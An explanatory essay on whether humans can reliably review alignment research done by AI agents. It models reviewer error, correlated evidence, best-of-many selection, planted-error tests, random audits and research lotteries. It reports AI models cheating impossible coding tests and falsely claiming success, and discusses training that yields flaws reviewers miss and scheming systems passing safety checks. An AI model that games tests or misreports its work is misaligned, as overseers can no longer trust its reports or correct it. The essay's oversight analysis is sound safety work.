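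Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that human judgment fails on such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Such cases are easy to find in hindsight, so they are little help in estimating how often experts make the same mistake. The trials in which reviewers missed most of the serious planted errors are better evidence that human judgment fails.

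Physicists corrected their mistake about the aether because they kept running experiments. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since a developer that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Much of Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on this risk, which applies mainly to later systems that could do irreversible harm. They acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. A developer can also usually withdraw a model that misbehaves in minor ways.

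### Errors that survive review

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in research by AI agents to be harder to find, mainly because of how developers train the agents. If people reward an agent for research they approve of, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow, and the large volume of research will pressure reviewers to hurry.

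The direct evidence for this is thin. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. These figures show that agents sometimes try to appear successful when they have not succeeded. But the tasks were impossible and the developers caught the behaviour, so the figures do not show whether errors become harder to detect as training continues.

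Bowkis and colleagues don't quantify how such errors would affect review, but an invented example shows why the type of error matters. Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are sound, and a reviewer passes 80% of the sound outputs and 30% of the flawed ones. The reviewer then passes 80 sound outputs and 270 flawed ones, so only 23% of the 350 that pass are sound.

A second reviewer with the same error rates checks those 350 outputs. If the two reviewers err independently, 64 sound and 81 flawed outputs pass, and the sound share rises from 23% to 44%. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, all 350 pass again and the share stays at 23%.

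Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 180 of the 900 flawed outputs have flaws that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer passes an eighth of the other 720. One reviewer still passes 270 flawed outputs, so a single review gives the same results as before. The table shows the share of sound work among the outputs that every reviewer passes.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Independent errors | 180 flaws that nobody can see | Identical errors |
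|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 68% | 22% | 23% |
| 4 | 85% | 19% | 23% |

In the middle column, a third and a fourth reviewer lower the sound share, because each rejects a fifth of the remaining sound work but cannot remove any of the 180 outputs with invisible flaws. Even if only 45 outputs had such flaws, the sound share would peak at about 46%.

Training agents to please the reviewer has a similar effect. If it raises the pass rate for flawed work from 30% to 60%, only 13% of the work that passes one review is sound, compared with 10% of all the work the agents produce. Better agents would help a great deal. If half of the 1,000 outputs were sound, 73% of the work that passed the original reviewer would be sound.

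### Adding up evidence that is not independent

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

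Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Ten papers each report a test that gives a reassuring result 80% of the time for a safe system and 40% of the time for a scheming one. If the tests are independent and all ten results are reassuring, the system is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to be safe as scheming, and the probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

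Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system gets reassuring results as often as a safe one. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring results is then about 9%. A thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%, much as adding reviewers does not remove an error they all share.

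Papers by AI agents are likely to depend on one another in this way more often than papers by people, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Some links, such as a shared method, are easy to spot, but others may be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues add that a link can appear suddenly when a new system gains an ability that earlier research had ruled out.

A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers, which would be easier to check for hidden links. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the full body from those studies alone, and the developer would score the studies by how accurate the predictions were. People could read the new studies,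 but if the original research was mistaken, a faithful summary would repeat its mistakes.

One reply is that readers who know that much AI research is wrong, but cannot tell which parts, will give it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. If so, poor AI research would mainly waste effort, and dangerous overconfidence would be less common.

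Whether this works depends on how readers discount the evidence. In the example above, a wary reader might treat each reassuring result as only 1.3 times as likely to come from a safe system as from a scheming one, instead of twice as likely. After ten papers, this reader puts the probability of scheming at 7%, close to the correct 9%. After a hundred papers, the reader's estimate is below one in a billion, though the correct figure is still 9%. Readers would have to limit the weight they give to the whole body of work, not just discount each paper. This would prevent this kind of overconfidence, but readers would learn little from the extra research.

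Developers may also be less wary than this reply assumes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a company report warning that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand over more of the review as well, because waiting for people slows the agents down.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

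Weak judgment does less harm in choosing among outputs than in certifying them. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.34, as in journal review, and reviewers share no errors, its correlation with true quality is √0.34 = 0.58. Suppose a developer gets one rating for each of 1,000 outputs and picks the output with the highest. If ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, the highest rating will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and that output's true quality will be on average 0.58 × 3.24 = 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

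That is a large gain from a very noisy reviewer. If the best 10% of outputs count as sound, the top-rated one is sound about three times in four. Ordinary shared error doesn't reduce this gain much. In the illustrative split used earlier for reviewers' ratings, shared error accounts for 10% of the variance. With that split, the correlation falls to 0.49 and the top-rated output's expected quality falls to 1.6 standard deviations above average.

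The result is very different if some outputs have flaws that reviewers find attractive. Suppose ten of the 1,000 contain a flaw that raises their rating by three standard deviations, perhaps because it makes the results look unusually clean. The top-rated output will then be one of those ten more than 90% of the time.

The contrast grows with more outputs. With 10,000 outputs and only random error, the winner's expected quality rises to 2.2 standard deviations above average. If 100 of the 10,000 have attractive flaws, a flawed one will almost certainly win. Nobody has measured how common such flaws are in AI-written alignment research, but the training that Bowkis and colleagues describe would tend to produce them.

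Even without such flaws, a one-in-four chance that the chosen output is unsound is far too high if that output is the main evidence that a system is safe. It is tolerable if the developer is only choosing which method to test next, because the test will probably expose a bad choice.

### Are the overseers like a funding body?

In the early stages of the plan, people set the targets and write the safety assessments. Later, agents invent the measures, propose research directions and increasingly write the assessments, while people evaluate the results, steer the programme and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that later stage to that of a funding body evaluating what its grants have produced.

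People who oversee automated alignment research resemble grant reviewers in several ways. A few people judge far more work than they could do themselves, rely on what the researchers tell them, and decide what gets more money. If they judge as grant reviewers do, they will recognise much of the weakest work but struggle to rank the rest.

However, most of the evidence on grant review is about proposals, whereas overseers would mainly judge finished work. Finished work should be easier to judge, as it was for the experts who rated AI ideas again after seeing the experiments. Overseers can also demand every log and line of code, and can have the same project repeated from the start with one thing changed. Funders can't do this with a human laboratory, because its researchers would remember their earlier results and could need years to repeat the work.

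In other respects, overseers of automated research are worse off than funders. The researchers a funder supports work in different laboratories, were trained by different people and often want to prove each other wrong, which helps them catch each other's mistakes. A thousand copies of one model offer much less of this protection. Developers can also train agents directly on reviewers' approval, far more intensively than grant applicants learn to write what panels like. Finally, panel members are roughly as capable as the applicants, while the plan is for people to eventually judge research by systems more capable than they are.

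The comparison is weakest for safety assessment, where it matters most. A funder with a fixed budget only needs to rank proposals, so if every reviewer scores every proposal a point too high, the same proposals still win. But a safety assessment that is too optimistic by the same amount for every system could lead a developer to deploy one it should have held back. A funder can also accept many failed projects if a few succeed, whereas a single wrong safety assessment could be catastrophic.

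### Which alignment research people can judge

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research about as well as they evaluate other science. He divides research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can settle many disputes with new data or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue.

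Much current alignment research is normal science by this definition. For example, researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it misbehaves on other tasks, or trace which parts of a network produce a false answer. They can experiment more freely than most scientists because they can inspect and alter everything inside a model and repeat a test within hours. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly good record of judging such work, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the remaining problems because they also want to automate biology and AI development.

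That record belongs to whole fields over decades, though, not to individual reviewers. Reviewers in the natural sciences agree with one another no more than those in the social sciences do. The sciences became reliable mostly because other people tried to use the results after review. Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on this mechanism. They differ more about how far developers can rely on it before they have to decide whether a system is safe.

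They also focus on different stages of AI development. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances, but he expects superintelligence to require them. He also accepts that even the safety case for the more modest system is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the whole sequence of systems up to superintelligence, and especially with that risk estimate.

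Some readers object that normal science also needs conceptual judgment. Suppose two teams measure how often a model lies. One counts false statements, and the other counts statements that contradict what the model says elsewhere. Both results replicate, but they differ by a factor of ten. Repeating the experiments won't resolve the difference. Someone has to realise that the teams are measuring different things, and that perhaps neither is measuring lying.

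Carlsmith's definition partly answers this objection, because it depends on how people can check an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. If someone suggests that the first measure counts honest mistakes, researchers can test this on questions the model clearly knows the answer to. But they can't test for a problem nobody has suggested, and when an agent reports that it found nothing wrong with an experiment, no single test can confirm that nothing is missing. Missing information is also what human and AI reviewers are worst at noticing, so this limit probably matters in practice.

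Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and people's research is also easier to judge because readers usually know more about the process. A reader of a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, and so mainly looks for honest mistakes. That evidence is weaker for an AI agent, so the reader has to rely more on the paper itself.

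Both sides hope the same two methods will work. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests it uses.

The other method is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, in a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, often by examining one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of those steps to remain hard to judge. They also point out that existing methods treat recombining the steps as simple, which it isn't if the evidence is linked. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that these questions call for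 experiments, and that automated researchers could run a great many. That seems right for methods that developers can test against known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers.

### Repeating finished work

Scientists correct many shared errors by replication, and automated research allows one kind of replication that takes little human time. A developer can rerun an agent's code, or have other agents repeat the experiment from its description. This would catch invented numbers and lucky runs.

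A second copy of the same model may also repeat the first one's mistakes, like the second reviewer who passed the same 350 outputs. Replications by a different company's model, or by people, would be more informative, but they would not help if everyone used the same flawed measure. The best way to find out whether an honesty test measures honesty is to try a different kind of test, and someone has to judge whether it is different enough.

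Existing research can also provide questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a human project that ended after the agents' training cutoff, and measuring how well they continue it. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who know little string theory to use AI systems to reproduce recent string theory results that the systems have never seen. If the physicists succeed, the method has helped them judge work they could not have judged alone.

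Such tests can show that an oversight method fails, but they are weaker evidence that it works, because they use questions that experts eventually settled. The questions that matter most for a safety assessment may be ones on which experts are still wrong.

### Planting errors in experimental designs

Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI help lets people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team searches for them.

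In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with the design of experiments. They took experiments from leading machine learning papers, wrote each one up as a proposal, and made a second version with one flaw that undermined what the experiment could show. One type of flaw changes something else along with the method being tested, so either change could explain a better result. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. AI models then had to pick the sounder of the two designs.

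Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 43%, though it was right in about 66% of single presentations, so its answer often depended on which design came first.

These scores probably understate how well the models recognise ordinary flaws. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy, and their human checkers estimated that 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. However, the models were shown the sound and flawed versions side by side, whereas a reviewer of a real proposal sees only one version.

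The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying than how many they made. They tended to prefer a flawed design if it looked more specific, more open or more conventional. One model defended a design that leaked information to the method being tested, on the grounds that the proposal disclosed the leak. An agent trained to satisfy such reviewers could learn to write proposals with these features, although Ebadian and colleagues did not test this.

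Some tests use real errors instead of planted ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors later acknowledged. But somebody had to notice those errors first, so such tests leave out errors that everyone has missed.

### Random audits

People already check a small, non-random sample of what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of these, or about 0.0001% or less of all transcripts. Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the flags are right, but nothing about what the monitors miss. These monitors look for harmful behaviour, not bad research, but the same problem would arise if they looked for both.

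A random sample would show how common serious flaws are, at least those the auditors can recognise. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen outputs in depth and find no serious flaw, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs have one. This assumes that they would notice every flaw. If they notice only 30%, roughly the detection rate in the trials with planted errors, the limit rises to 3.3%. If they never notice a certain type of flaw, the audit provides no upper limit on how common it is.

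Planted errors and random audits therefore work best together, because planted errors measure how much the audits would miss. Auditors should also have the agents' logs, which greatly improved detection of hidden errors in the one test described earlier. The case for combining these methods is an inference from how audits and review work elsewhere, and a developer would have to try the combination to learn what it costs and how many errors it finds.

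A random audit estimates how common flaws are across all outputs, but a single flawed output can make a safety assessment fail. A developer would have to examine every output that the assessment depends on heavily, and use random audits to decide how much to trust the rest.

### Drawing lots for research directions

Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as one of the tasks on which human judgment is flawed. A developer could use a partial lottery to choose among research directions proposed by AI systems, as funders in New Zealand and Switzerland do with grant proposals. This is an extrapolation, because those funders choose among proposals written by people.

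Drawing directions at random from a shortlist lowers their expected value. Suppose a developer has resources for 20 of 100 proposed directions, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.58 with their true value. The 20 with the highest ratings will average 0.81 standard deviations better than a typical proposal, while 20 drawn at random from the 40 with the highest ratings will average only 0.56 better.

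In return, the programme would depend less on beliefs that all its reviewers share. An approach that both the human and AI reviewers underrate could still be tried if it passed the first screening. As with a grant lottery, the results would also show how well the ratings predict success. AI agents might finish such projects in days, so these results could come much sooner than they do for a funder. This would still require a trustworthy way to measure success, which may not exist for conceptual work.

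A funder loses little by drawing lots between two grant proposals that look equally good, because either is a reasonable use of the money. Drawing lots cannot help reviewers decide whether a safety claim is true, because it adds no evidence. If they cannot tell whether a system is safe, the developer can gather more evidence or decide not to deploy it.
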